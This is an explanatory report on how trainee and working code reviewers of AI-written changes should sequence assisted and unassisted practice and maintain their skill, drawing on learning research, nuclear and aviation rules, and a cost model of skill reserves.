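For most trainee reviewers, the safest order is probably to practise without the assistant until they reach a set standard, and only then with it. Complete beginners may learn faster if they first see how an expert reviews a few cases. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments that varied the order of AI help used essays, maths and reading, and none trained people to review AI outputs.

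A company running a twelve-week course for junior code reviewers could keep the assistant off until a trainee passes a test. It could start with a lot of help and gradually withdraw it as the trainee improves. It could have the assistant on every other day. Or it could leave the assistant on from the first day, which is what happens if new staff get the same tools as everyone else.

Much of the research is about the order within a single case or session, which is narrower than the order of a whole course and easy to confuse with it. For example, a trainee who always gives a verdict before seeing the assistant's tries every case alone first, but never practices for a whole day without the assistant.

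### Trying before getting help

The learning scientist Manu Kapur coined the term "productive failure" for teaching in which students try to solve a problem before being taught how. Most of them fail, and the teacher then explains the right method and compares it with what they tried. In Kapur's studies, these students have tended to understand the ideas better afterwards than students who heard the explanation first. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo, 2026) summarises Kapur's explanation that trying first makes the work harder but also brings to mind what students already know, and that this benefit outweighs the added difficulty unless the work becomes so hard that they give up.

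The explanation afterwards is essential, so a company that keeps the assistant off but skips the explanation shouldn't expect the benefits Kapur found.

*Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports the best test of the idea with AI. People practised school maths problems with different kinds of help, then answered new but similar questions without help. In the first experiment, of 1,200 participants, those who saw explanations written by a language model learned more than those who saw only the correct answers. The benefit was largest for people who had tried the problem before reading the explanation.

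This seems to conflict with the experiments on meals and health claims, in which judging first gave people no detectable advantage later. The difference may be that people have to work out the answer to a maths problem. In the other experiments, they chose between a few possible answers, so they could guess and wait for the AI's answer. A code reviewer who only has to enter "approve" or "reject" can do the same. A reviewer who has to mark the faulty line and say what could go wrong is doing something more like solving a maths problem.

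Rotter and colleagues tested the timing of help more directly, with 105 students learning from a text. One group could use a chatbot at any time, another couldn't use it at all, and for the third, a program decided when to allow it. Researchers had trained the program with a reward based partly on productive failure. Students with timed access did better on the final test than students with unrestricted access, and judged their own performance more accurately.

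Rotter and colleagues conclude that timed access to AI is better than either unrestricted access or no AI. Their evidence is weaker for the comparison with no AI, because that comparison was exploratory and the advantages they single out are fewer errors and less time during the task. These would matter to a company that wants trainees to get through more cases, but they don't show that the trainees would learn more.

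### Showing beginners how

A reviewer who tries first without knowing what a permission check is can stare at a code change for an hour and not learn to spot a missing one. In research on worked examples, which are problems that come with a full written solution, beginners often learned more from studying the solution than from searching for their own. Searching leaves them little attention for noticing how the method works.

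The advantage shrinks as people learn, and can turn into a disadvantage. Slava Kalyuga, an educational psychologist, and colleagues called this the expertise reversal effect. People who already know the method still have to read the explanation and fit it to what they know, which takes effort they could have spent on practice. So problems should gradually replace the examples. In a course for code reviewers, the first example might show a complete review. In the next, the expert might trace where the customer number comes from and leave the verdict to the trainee. Eventually the trainee would get only the code.

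*LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026), a paper about AI help with writing maths problems, summarises research showing benefits from making information explicit at first and then requiring learners to produce more of it themselves. It also describes Koedinger and Aleven's "assistance dilemma", in which neither more nor less help is better in general.

This is a good argument for starting with worked examples, but a much weaker one for starting with an ordinary AI assistant. A worked example shows every step, and the learner's only task is to study them. An assistant that just reports "no problems found" doesn't show the steps behind that verdict. One that explains its verdict is closer to a worked example, but the trainee can accept the verdict without reading the explanation.

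Worked examples are also supposed to be correct. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues (2026) in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than those who saw no explanation. But in the second maths experiment by Kumar and colleagues, people who saw explanations with wrong arithmetic or wrong final answers still learned more than those who saw only the correct answer, though less than those who saw correct explanations. A trainee reviewer is poorly placed to tell which kind of error an explanation contains, so it would be sensible to have an experienced colleague check the examples first.

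Fading is also hard to time. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) points out that a chatbot adapts its help as the conversation goes on, so it isn't clear when to withdraw that help or by how much. The workplace-learning tool described in *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026) takes a simple approach, restricting the help a learner can request on a project once they begin an independent attempt at it. The paper reports tests of whether the software works as intended, and doesn't claim to have shown that people learn more with it.

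None of the experiments in which people did worse after using AI tested fading, so they don't count against it. Liu and colleagues, for example, removed the AI all at once and without warning.

### How the learner's level decides

Productive failure requires learners who know enough to make a sensible attempt and to see afterwards why it failed, while worked examples help learners who don't yet know that much. The two approaches therefore conflict less than they seem to. A trainee could study examples until they can make a sensible attempt, then start attempting tasks before reading the explanations.

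That level can differ between kinds of fault. A trainee who spent two years writing payment software may quickly notice a wrong currency conversion but not know how to look for a missing permission check. That trainee needs examples for permission checks and would waste time on ones about currencies.

Research on AI help doesn't yet show such a neat pattern. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. This is consistent with building skill before introducing the assistant, and with the puzzle experiment in which weaker participants appeared to lose from help and stronger ones to gain. But they also cite Cruces and colleagues, who found that adults with less education kept some of their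 gains after losing access to the AI.

Expertise reversal implies that beginners benefit most from help, but the junior lawyers gained nothing. Perhaps the senior lawyers learned by comparing the AI's draft with what they would have written, while the juniors had nothing to compare it with. An assistant that does the work may teach the most to people who can already do that work. If so, expertise reversal would apply to explanations written for beginners, and much less to tools that produce finished work.

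### Early and late access to a chatbot

A few experiments have varied when people could use AI. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 U.S. adults to imagine they sat on the council of a city whose water a company had contaminated. The company offered to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay explaining whether they would accept the offer. They had either 10 or 30 minutes. A chatbot that had all the documents was available for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

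Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of whether a source was trustworthy. They lost points for made-up content, repetition and writing errors. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the documents as they could remember.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled (of 7), 30 minutes |
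|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

The effect of timing clearly depended on how long people had. With 10 minutes, people who started with the chatbot wrote significantly better essays than those who got it at the end. With 30 minutes the pattern reversed, but none of the differences in essay scores between groups was statistically significant.

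The comparison between the first and last thirds is the most useful for a course designer, because both groups had 10 minutes with the chatbot and 20 without it, and only the order differed. The group that worked alone first scored 1.26 points higher. People who had the chatbot first didn't seem to make much use of their 20 minutes alone. Compared with people in the same condition who had only 10 minutes in total, they produced 0.28 more arguments that the chatbot hadn't given them. For people who had the chatbot last, the increase was 1.80.

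With 30 minutes, people who got the chatbot late made about as many arguments as people who never got it, but their essays were significantly less one-sided. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added an average of about two arguments for it once they could use the chatbot. A reviewer who has already examined a change might benefit in the same way from an assistant that lists what they overlooked.

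The experiment didn't measure whether anyone became better at this kind of judgement, because nobody had to assess a new case alone. The memory test was the closest measure. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout remembered significantly fewer documents than those who never had it, and were worse at saying which sources were trustworthy (34 percent correct, compared with 44 percent).

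The best-known study of order is also one of the weakest. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays in three sessions with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. In a fourth session, some of the ChatGPT users and some of the people who had worked without tools swapped conditions. The researchers reported weaker links between brain signals in those who switched to no tools, which they took as a sign of "under-engagement", and better recall in those who switched to ChatGPT. These results seem to support working alone first.

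Only 18 people took part in the fourth session, an average of nine for each order. One group wrote alone while the other used ChatGPT, so a difference between them could come from the order or from the tool they used that day. Isolating the effect of order would have required both groups to finish with the same unassisted test.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) add several objections in their *Comment on* the study. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. People in the fourth session were writing on topics they had already written about, and no group kept its original tool for comparison, so familiarity could explain some of the changes. The study's results and discussion sections contradict each other on which of the two groups was better at quoting its own essays. Weaker links between brain signals may also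 reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. The fourth session is too small and too confounded to be evidence for any order.

### Having the assistant from the first day

Some people learn more when they have AI from the start. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of them could use any AI tool. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, that half scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other half, which averaged 56.3 percent. A week later, it was still 3.9 points ahead. Everyone also wrote a second essay without AI, and the group that had been allowed AI for the first essay wrote better ones.

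This is the best evidence for giving assistance from the first day. It is hard to dismiss because the students worked in a supervised room, all had the same amount of time, and took another test after a delay, which most of the experiments that found harm did not include. But the gain of 7.2 points was small, equal to about a third of a question on the five-question first test.

The result makes sense because the AI took over work that the test didn't measure. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, and the test asked about facts and mechanisms, which they could learn by reading. Similarly, an assistant that drafts a reviewer's comments to the programmer might leave more time for reading code, whereas one that finds the faults would take over the skill the trainee is there to learn.

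How the students used the AI may have mattered too. Those who mainly asked for explanations still had their advantage a week later, while those who had the AI write for them did not. But the second group was only 9 percent of the AI users, probably about seven people, and they had chosen to use it that way.

Thirty-five minutes is also much shorter than a reviewer's career. Trattner describes a working paper in which Strömberg and colleagues (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell, and their entrance exam scores later fell by more. The students weren't assigned to use AI, so the estimates depend on assumptions about how they would have done without it. The results are still a reason not to assume that a gain after one session will keep growing over a year.

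Without any unassisted practice, an organisation would also have only assisted scores, which can hide a lack of skill.

### Alternating throughout

There is a reasonable case for alternating unassisted and assisted practice. Trainees regularly practise recalling what they know over a period of weeks, and they learn to work with the tool they will use in the job. The organisation also regularly sees how they perform without assistance. If trainees instead pass a test and never work unassisted again, they lose the recall practice and the organisation stops getting unassisted results.

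The drawback is that trainees get help with half their practice at the stage when they have the most to learn. They may also carry habits between assisted and unassisted days. Pedersen and colleagues suggested this as a reason Polish doctors found fewer growths on the days without AI.

None of the studies in which people alternated between unassisted and assisted practice compared alternating with another order. Everyone in the month-long study of fake news followed the same sequence, as did everyone in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, so neither study can show whether a different sequence would have taught them more.

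Trainees in radiology, endoscopy and pathology learn to judge images, often with an AI system whose marks they have to accept or reject. If a trial has assigned such trainees to different orders of unassisted and assisted practice, its results should count for more than the evidence from essays and school maths. Course designers in these fields should look for such a trial before borrowing a sequence from another subject.

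### Proposals from medical education

Medical educators have suggested rules for when trainees should use AI. Neither of the two described here comes with evidence that trainees who follow it keep more skill.

An article by Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2025) concentrates on the supervisor. When a trainee has used AI on a case, the supervisor asks for the diagnosis and the evidence behind it, discusses how the trainee used the AI, then gives feedback and advice about using it in future. This method doesn't settle whether unassisted or assisted practice should come first, but it gives the trainee a reason to think before the conversation and could expose someone who has copied an answer. It would be easy to adapt for code review, though it takes up the time of the most experienced staff.

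The other is the SCAN framework, from Tsim and colleagues, which sorts each task by what the trainee knows and what the AI can do. In the "Substitute" zone, the trainee lacks the knowledge for the task and the AI does it. In the "Aid" zone, the AI supports a trainee who still does the reasoning. In the "Complement" zone, a trainee with established skill uses AI to do more than either could alone. In the "Non-Negotiable" zone, trainees learn from a human expert because the task needs human judgement or is one they shouldn't hand over to AI. As trainees learn, a task should move towards zones where they work more independently.

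SCAN challenges the idea of a pass mark for a whole course. Tsim and colleagues argue that fixed phases ignore differences between trainees and between tasks, and that a trainee may be ready for AI on one task while still needing an expert for another. The same applies to currency conversions and permission checks, which is a good reason to set standards for each kind of fault.

The framework is harder to apply to reviewing than to other medical work. Tsim and colleagues say that a trainee in the Substitute zone can't independently verify the AI's output. A reviewer's job is to verify outputs, so a reviewer shouldn't work in that zone until someone else does the checking.

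SCAN also relies on trainees to judge which zone they are in, and two studies that Tsim and colleagues cite suggest they would do this badly. In a study of 157 first-year medical students working with simulated patients, between 95 and 98 percent overestimated their own performance. In the other, teams of students got between 23 and 74 percent of diagnoses right, while their confidence ranged from 71 to 86 percent. Tsim and colleagues want their framework to correct such misjudgement by making trainees more aware of their own thinking. Testing trainees without AI, and using the results to decide when they get assistance, would be more reliable than asking them if they feel ready.

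### A programme for junior code reviewers

The programme below is for a junior reviewer who checks AI-written changes to a web service. It covers four kinds of fault: missing permission checks, unsafe handling of user input, wrong calculations, and data lost when two people save at once. In the last column, "direct evidence" means experiments in which people judged an AI's advice, even if they weren't code reviewers. "Analogy" means evidence from other kinds of learning or automation, and "judgement" means a choice that nobody has tested.

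| Step | What the trainee does | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unassisted baseline (week 1) | Reviews 80 changes alone: 40 sound, and ten with each kind of fault | Judgement. Later scores need something to compare with, but the size of the test is a choice |
| 2. Practice with feedback (weeks 1 to 7) | For faults they rarely catch, studies an expert's written reviews, then completes partly written ones. For the others, reviews the change first and reads the expert's explanation afterwards | Analogy with worked examples, productive failure and the maths experiments |
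| 3. Pass mark (week 8) | Catches at least 28 of 40 faults and wrongly flags at most 4 of 40 sound changes, on two new sets | Judgement. No experiment has shown that passing first protects the skill later |
| 4. Assisted practice, own judgement first (weeks 9 to 12) | Marks any fault and gives a reason before seeing the assistant's verdict | Direct evidence that this reduces deference, but not that it builds skill |
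| 5. Cases with wrong advice (same weeks) | Gets sound advice on most cases and wrong advice on some, and finds out which after each case | Analogy with operators of simulated industrial plants |
| 6. Delayed unassisted retest (two months after passing) | Reviews 80 new changes alone | Analogy for the delay, since learning research shows that scores straight after practice can mislead. Judgement for the date |

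The baseline determines how each trainee starts the second step. For example, anyone who catches two or fewer of the ten faults of one kind might begin with written reviews. A trainee who catches half of such faults on average has only about a 5 percent chance of scoring that low, so this rule would rarely send a capable person back to the examples. Taking the baseline may also help trainees learn. According to *Struggle First, Prompt Later* (2025), earlier research found that trying to answer questions before studying a subject helps people learn it, even if they can then use online resources.

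The third step uses two sets of cases because a single test lets too many weak reviewers through. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of faults in the long run has about a 13 percent chance of catching 28 or more out of 40, but less than a 2 percent chance of doing so twice. A reviewer who catches 80 percent has about a 92 percent chance of passing both tests. These figures leave out the limit on false alarms, which will fail a few more people at every skill level. The 70 percent standard is arbitrary. A company should set its own by asking how many missed faults it could tolerate if the assistant went down for a week, and should set a higher one for permission checks if a leak of customer records would be its worst accident.

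A trainee could also reach a total of 28 with a serious gap, by catching nearly every fault of three kinds and none of the fourth. The company could add a minimum for each kind, such as five out of ten, and keep the assistant off only for the kinds where the trainee hasn't met that minimum. That would follow the advice of Tsim and colleagues without relying on trainees to assess themselves.

The company selected these trainees for two good scores, so their results will tend to drop at the retest through regression to the mean, even if nobody has lost any skill. A trainee who would catch 70 percent of faults in the long run averages about 75 percent on the tests they pass, so we should expect a drop of about five points. A much larger drop, or repeatedly missing the same kind of fault, is a reason to go back to the second step for that kind of fault.

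The four tests contain 320 cases in total. At six minutes each, they would take a trainee 32 hours, and somebody has to prepare and verify all of them. A small company might halve the number of cases and accept a less precise pass mark. That would be better than dropping the retest, because only the retest shows what trainees can still do alone after weeks of working with the assistant.

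## How much unassisted practice should working reviewers keep up?

Nobody has measured how much unassisted practice reviewers of AI outputs need. Nuclear and aviation regulators set minimums for their own professions, but these are mostly amounts of time or numbers of repetitions, which may not translate into skill at reviewing. An organisation would do better to decide what share of errors its reviewers must be able to catch alone, test whether they still can, and adjust the amount of practice accordingly. It can let some skills lapse, but only where something else would catch the errors in time.

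### How fast unused skills fade

Gan and Gan cite two reviews of research on how people lose skills. Arthur and colleagues (1998) found that people lose unused skills faster when the task is mental or demands accuracy than when it is physical. Vlasblom and colleagues (2020) found that retention in safety-critical professions depended on the initial training, on practice or refresher courses, and on how complex the task was.

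Reviewing is mental work that demands accuracy, so it is probably one of the skills that fade faster, as the pilots' thinking skills did. Practice should concentrate on the steps the assistant has taken over completely. For example, if the assistant finds every missing permission check, reviewers should practice finding them unaided rather than waste an hour on naming conventions.

How often reviewers need to practice a skill also depends on its complexity. Tracing a customer number through four modules takes several steps, any of which a reviewer could forget, so it presumably needs more frequent practice than noticing a password written into the code.

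Reviewers can also practise outside live work. Gan and Gan cite a review by McGaghie and colleagues (2011) in which medical simulation combined with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. A software company could build exercises from old code changes with known faults. Reviewers would then find out what they had missed, which they often don't in live work. But the exercises may not cover the range of faults in current code, especially after the company changes the AI model that writes it.

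### What reactor operators have to do

American reactor operators must work a minimum amount each calendar quarter to stay eligible to run the controls. The federal rules in eCFR's *Licenses* set the minimum at seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts, or about 60 hours. For reactors that don't generate power, such as research reactors, it is four hours.

Operators who fall short have to return under supervision. Someone with authority at the plant must certify that the operators' qualifications are current and that they have completed at least 40 hours of shift work under a licensed operator, in the position they will fill. Those hours must include a full tour of the plant and all the required shift handovers, which seem designed to update operators on what has changed as well as restore their skill.

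Operators also have to pass a written examination and an annual operating test. The *Inspection Manual* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines "annual" as at least once every calendar year. By that definition alone, an operator could take one test in January and the next in December of the following year, 23 months later.

Between tests, operators rehearse rare events. The standard list has twelve operations and emergencies that they practise every year, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and fifteen more that they practise every two years. One of the fifteen is the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. Plants can use a simulator for exercises they don't carry out on the real reactor, and the NRC can approve a different training programme instead.

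These were the rules in August 2026, but they may change. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026) lists the regulations on operators' licences among those the commission was revising.

A software company would gain little by copying only the shift requirement. Under that rule, operators must perform their normal functions, but they can do so with the plant's automation running. Reviewers who had the assistant on all day would easily meet an equivalent minimum and might never judge a change alone. The company would have to count only reviews done with the assistant off, which the review software could log automatically.

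The supervised return is easier to copy. A reviewer who had missed the minimum practice could judge changes on their own, while a colleague with recent practice checked every decision before release. The equivalent of the operating test would be an unassisted test on new cases, with some of the rare but serious faults in every round.

### What pilots have to do, and what nobody counted

Airline pilots have a simpler minimum. Under eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, an airline may use a pilot only if they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the type of aircraft to be flown within the preceding 90 days. Those made in an approved simulator count. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires pilots who miss the minimum to re-establish their recent experience.

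Three reviews would give a code reviewer almost no practice at finding faults. Every landing gives a pilot practice at landing, but a reviewer practices finding faults only when there is one to find. If 5 percent of changes are faulty, the chance of at least one fault in three changes is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. A reviewer would need 200 ordinary changes to meet ten faults on average. Planting ten known faults in a set of 40 changes gives the same amount of practice in a fifth of the time, so a minimum for reviewers should count faults as well as reviews.

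Neither rule says how much flying pilots must do by hand. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include manual flying in both training and ordinary flights. According to Gan and Gan's summary, the FAA reasoned that constant use of automation doesn't reinforce manual skills. A joint government-industry working group made a similar recommendation later that year.

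This was advice, and the FAA didn't know whether anyone had taken it. In 2016, the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots who used automation stayed proficient in manual flight, and was poorly placed to find out how often pilots flew by hand. A company that merely encourages reviewers to switch the assistant off occasionally will probably end up in the same position, because reviewers with thirty changes waiting have a strong reason to leave it on.

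Gan and Gan suggest that organisations combine the three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum volume of unaided checking, a periodic unaided test and a supervised return. They would set the minimum by the share of errors that reviewers need to catch, rather than by hours. No organisation seems to have tested this proposal on reviewers of AI outputs.

### Why a sensible manager might keep too little skill

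Reviewers check work more slowly by hand than with a good tool, so unassisted practice raises labour costs. Gan and Gan model an organisation that knows this and also knows that skills fade. It chooses the amounts of practice and training that minimise its total costs, including the harm from missed errors.

How much skill an organisation pays for depends on what an extra unit, measured in d′², is worth. Suppose reviewers working alone catch half of all errors, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and the organisation pays to raise their skill by one unit. The training costs the same whichever checker they use, if any. By the model's formula, they would catch about 11 more of every 100 errors with no checker, about 7 more with the weakest of the three checkers in the simulation, about 2 more with the middle one, and about 0.1 more with the best one.

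The table shows where this leads after a long period without an outage. All the figures are simulated.

| Checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with the checker | Errors caught when it first fails | One period later | Five periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% |

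The organisation with the best checker still does a little training, because in the model the first units of training cost less than practice. It recovers fairly quickly because new training takes effect after a single period. A company that needed months to train a reviewer would spend much longer near the 21.5 percent.

In the simulation, which uses illustrative values, reviewers lose 15 percent of their skill each period, and outages are rare but last about eight periods on average. The result can reverse if the organisation has a weak checker and tolerates only a false alarm rate under about 2.3 percent, because extra skill and a better checker can then make each other more valuable.

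In this model, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors over the long run, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. During outages, it misses more than the other does, 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent. If every error does the same harm and errors arrive at a steady rate, the manager is right to keep less skill.

Errors may not arrive at a steady rate, though. An update that disables the checker could also introduce faults into the code. An attacker who knew about the outage would choose its first day, when reviewers in the organisation with the best checker miss 78.5 percent of errors. Managers also have less reason to pay to maintain reviewers' skill when someone else suffers the harm. With the middle checker, reviewers' catch rate at the start of an outage drops from 50 to 23 percent if the organisation bears only 30 percent of the damage.

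Requiring a minimum level of skill would deal with both problems, at a moderate cost in this model. A rule that reviewers must always be able to catch half of all errors alone adds nothing to costs for organisations using the two weaker checkers, because they already keep enough skill. For those using the best checker, it adds about 15 percent.

### How large a reserve, and how much practice

Training that begins on the day of an outage comes too late for the first decisions, so reviewers have to make them with the skill they already have. Gan and Gan calculate how much extra skill an organisation needs to cover this gap, assuming that reviewers lose 10 percent of their skill each period and that new training first helps four periods after the outage begins.

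If they start with exactly the skill required, which we can call 1, they have 0.90 in the second period, 0.81 in the third and 0.729 in the fourth. To have 1 left in the fourth period, they must start with:

1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

More generally, if a share q of skill survives each period and training takes L periods to help, the starting skill must be at least the required skill divided by q^(L−1). The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If training takes four periods, the starting skill must be at least 1.17 times the required skill with a loss of 5 percent per period, and 1.95 times with a loss of 20 percent. If the loss is 10 percent but training takes twelve periods, it must be at least 3.19 times the required skill.

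The multiple applies to skill measured as d′² above the level of untrained people, so it can't be applied directly to a catch rate. Suppose the company wants reviewers working alone to catch at least 70 percent of faults at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and untrained people have a d′² of 0.25, as in the simulation. Reviewers then need a skill of 4.46. If they started at that level, they would catch only 59 percent of faults by the fourth period. To still catch 70 percent by then, they would have to start at 6.11, which means catching about 81 percent at the start.

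This is probably too cautious for reviewers, because an outage forces them to work unassisted all day. If that practice keeps their skill from fading, they need no reserve. But unassisted work teaches people less when they don't learn what they missed, and during an outage the company may have nobody free to tell them.

Training that was already under way before the outage also reduces the reserve. If enough arrives each period to replace the 10 percent that reviewers lose, their skill stays at 1 and they can start at 1. The same accounting gives the amount of practice needed in normal times:

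skill next period = q × skill now + what practice and training add

Skill stays level when practice and training add back what fades. A company could find out by experiment how much practice that takes. As a made-up example, suppose it randomly splits its reviewers into two halves, both with a skill score of 4.46. One half reviews only with the assistant for a quarter and then scores 4.01. The other half also reviews 30 changes without it, with feedback, and scores 4.31. The practice added 0.30, or 0.01 per change, so replacing the loss of 0.45 would take about 45 changes a quarter, assuming each one adds the same amount.

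Few companies could measure this precisely. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, one reviewer's score at this level has a standard error of about 1.1. Even with 100 reviewers in each half, the 95 percent interval for the difference of 0.30 would run from about zero to 0.60. At six minutes per case, the test would take each reviewer 20 hours. Several companies could pool their results, or a large one could wait a year for the difference to grow.

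A small company has to guess how much practice its reviewers need. It could start with an amount it can easily fit in, such as 20 minutes a week on old changes with known faults, and increase it if the team's unassisted scores fall below the standard. Weekly sessions are better than one long session per quarter, because spreading practice out makes memories last longer. The company would still need the periodic test, because a practice log shows only that reviewers practiced.

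### Which skills can lapse?

People have always let skills go when tools made them unnecessary. In Chief Learning Officer's *Deskilling, AI and the questions we should be asking* (2026), a learning strategist at a behavioural health provider accepts that deskilling isn't always bad and asks how much is appropriate, where, and with what safeguards. The American Medical Association (AMA) and the Digital Medicine Society take a similar position in their framework for physicians, which aims "not to preserve every task physicians perform today", according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*.

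Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, used to worry that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the technology has improved enough to handle many of those complications.

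The outcome for surgery is reassuring, but the transition is less so. If young surgeons lacked the old skill while some complications still required it, their patients were relying on older colleagues. A company whose code assistant will be excellent in ten years has the same problem until then. Chehade himself says that people have to work towards such solutions.

A more radical argument is that human reviewers will soon be unnecessary. TechTarget quotes a viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA* predicting that AI alone will probably provide better care than physicians, with or without AI, at least in the cognitive parts of medicine, and that the gap will widen as AI improves and physicians lose skill. Its writers include the head of a health company and a venture capitalist, who may have a financial interest in the prediction. If the prediction is right about a particular task, a hospital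 would have little reason to keep doctors in practice at it. But someone would first have to show that AI alone does better on that task, and keep checking that it still does as patients and software change.

Even with current tools, a spare checker or the option to wait can reduce the unassisted skill that reviewers need to keep in reserve, sometimes to zero. In Gan and Gan's model, the reviewers who catch 21.5 percent of errors alone would catch about 53 percent with a spare checker as good as the weakest of the three. But the calculation assumes that the spare checker is independent of the reviewers and doesn't fail at the same time as the main one. Two tools that use the same AI model or cloud provider could easily fail together.

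Waiting works for a new feature but not for an urgent security fix or a patient in an emergency department. Accepting more false alarms helps in more situations. In the model, reviewers working without the assistant need about half as much skill to catch 90 percent of errors at a false-alarm rate of 20 percent as at 5 percent. However, they would then flag 200 of every 1,000 sound changes instead of 50, and somebody has to separate those from the faulty ones. If a specialist does this without the assistant, the company still depends on unassisted skill, though in fewer people.

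A column published by HFMA, a healthcare finance association, argues that every American hospital has backup generators and an emergency plan for power cuts, so it should also have a plan for working through an AI outage. The Chief Learning Officer piece adds that not everyone has the same technology. A reviewer who moves to a company with a weaker assistant, or none, will need skills that the previous employer could let lapse.

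Gan and Gan recommend regularly scoring the checker by itself on new cases from current work, so that silent failures show up. People must work out the right answers to those cases without relying on the checker, so it is safer for an organisation to let most of its reviewers lose a skill than to let all of them lose it. A few well-practised people could set the answers for the tests, handle urgent work during an outage and supervise colleagues returning to unassisted review.

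Code reviewers can reasonably let their memory of a library's exact syntax lapse, because they can look it up in the documentation within seconds and mistakes usually show up when the code runs. They have more reason to stay practised at recognising a missing permission check, because the code still runs without one.

### What employers were doing in late 2026

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported in October that hospitals were introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. The American health system Banner Health reviews every AI tool against a framework before trainees can use it, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). Its president of academic delivery warned that AI might be weakening clinical skills unnoticed.

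Screening tools in this way could protect trainees from never-skilling if the hospital delays or restricts tools that do the trainees' thinking for them. It does less for experienced doctors, who may need regular unassisted work more than restrictions on new tools. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, was still asking which skills clinicians need to retain. Tanner quotes him as saying that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". A hospital that noticed this discomfort would have good reason to test for lost skill, though the discomfort isn't itself evidence of it.

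Even less information is public about software companies, and none seems to have published a minimum amount of unassisted review for its staff. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations using AI agents rotate their overseers, teach them to recognise fatigue and adopt procedures that preserve their knowledge of the field. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. Rotation might reduce this fatigue, but reviewers who move from one assisted task to another still get no unassisted practice.

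No hospital or software company appears to have published unassisted test scores from before and after it introduced such measures. Without such scores, the announcements show that employers are worried, but not that the measures preserve skill.

Some existing routines could provide practice and measurements with little extra work. The AMA describes three hospitals where an AI tool reads plain X-rays at night, when patients would otherwise wait two or three hours for a radiologist. Emergency doctors decide what to do with the patient based on the AI's reading, and a radiologist reviews the findings in the morning. If the radiologists judged each image before seeing what the AI had found, they would keep practising the skill. The hospital would also have a daily record of how often they and the AI disagreed, though someone would have to work out who had been right.
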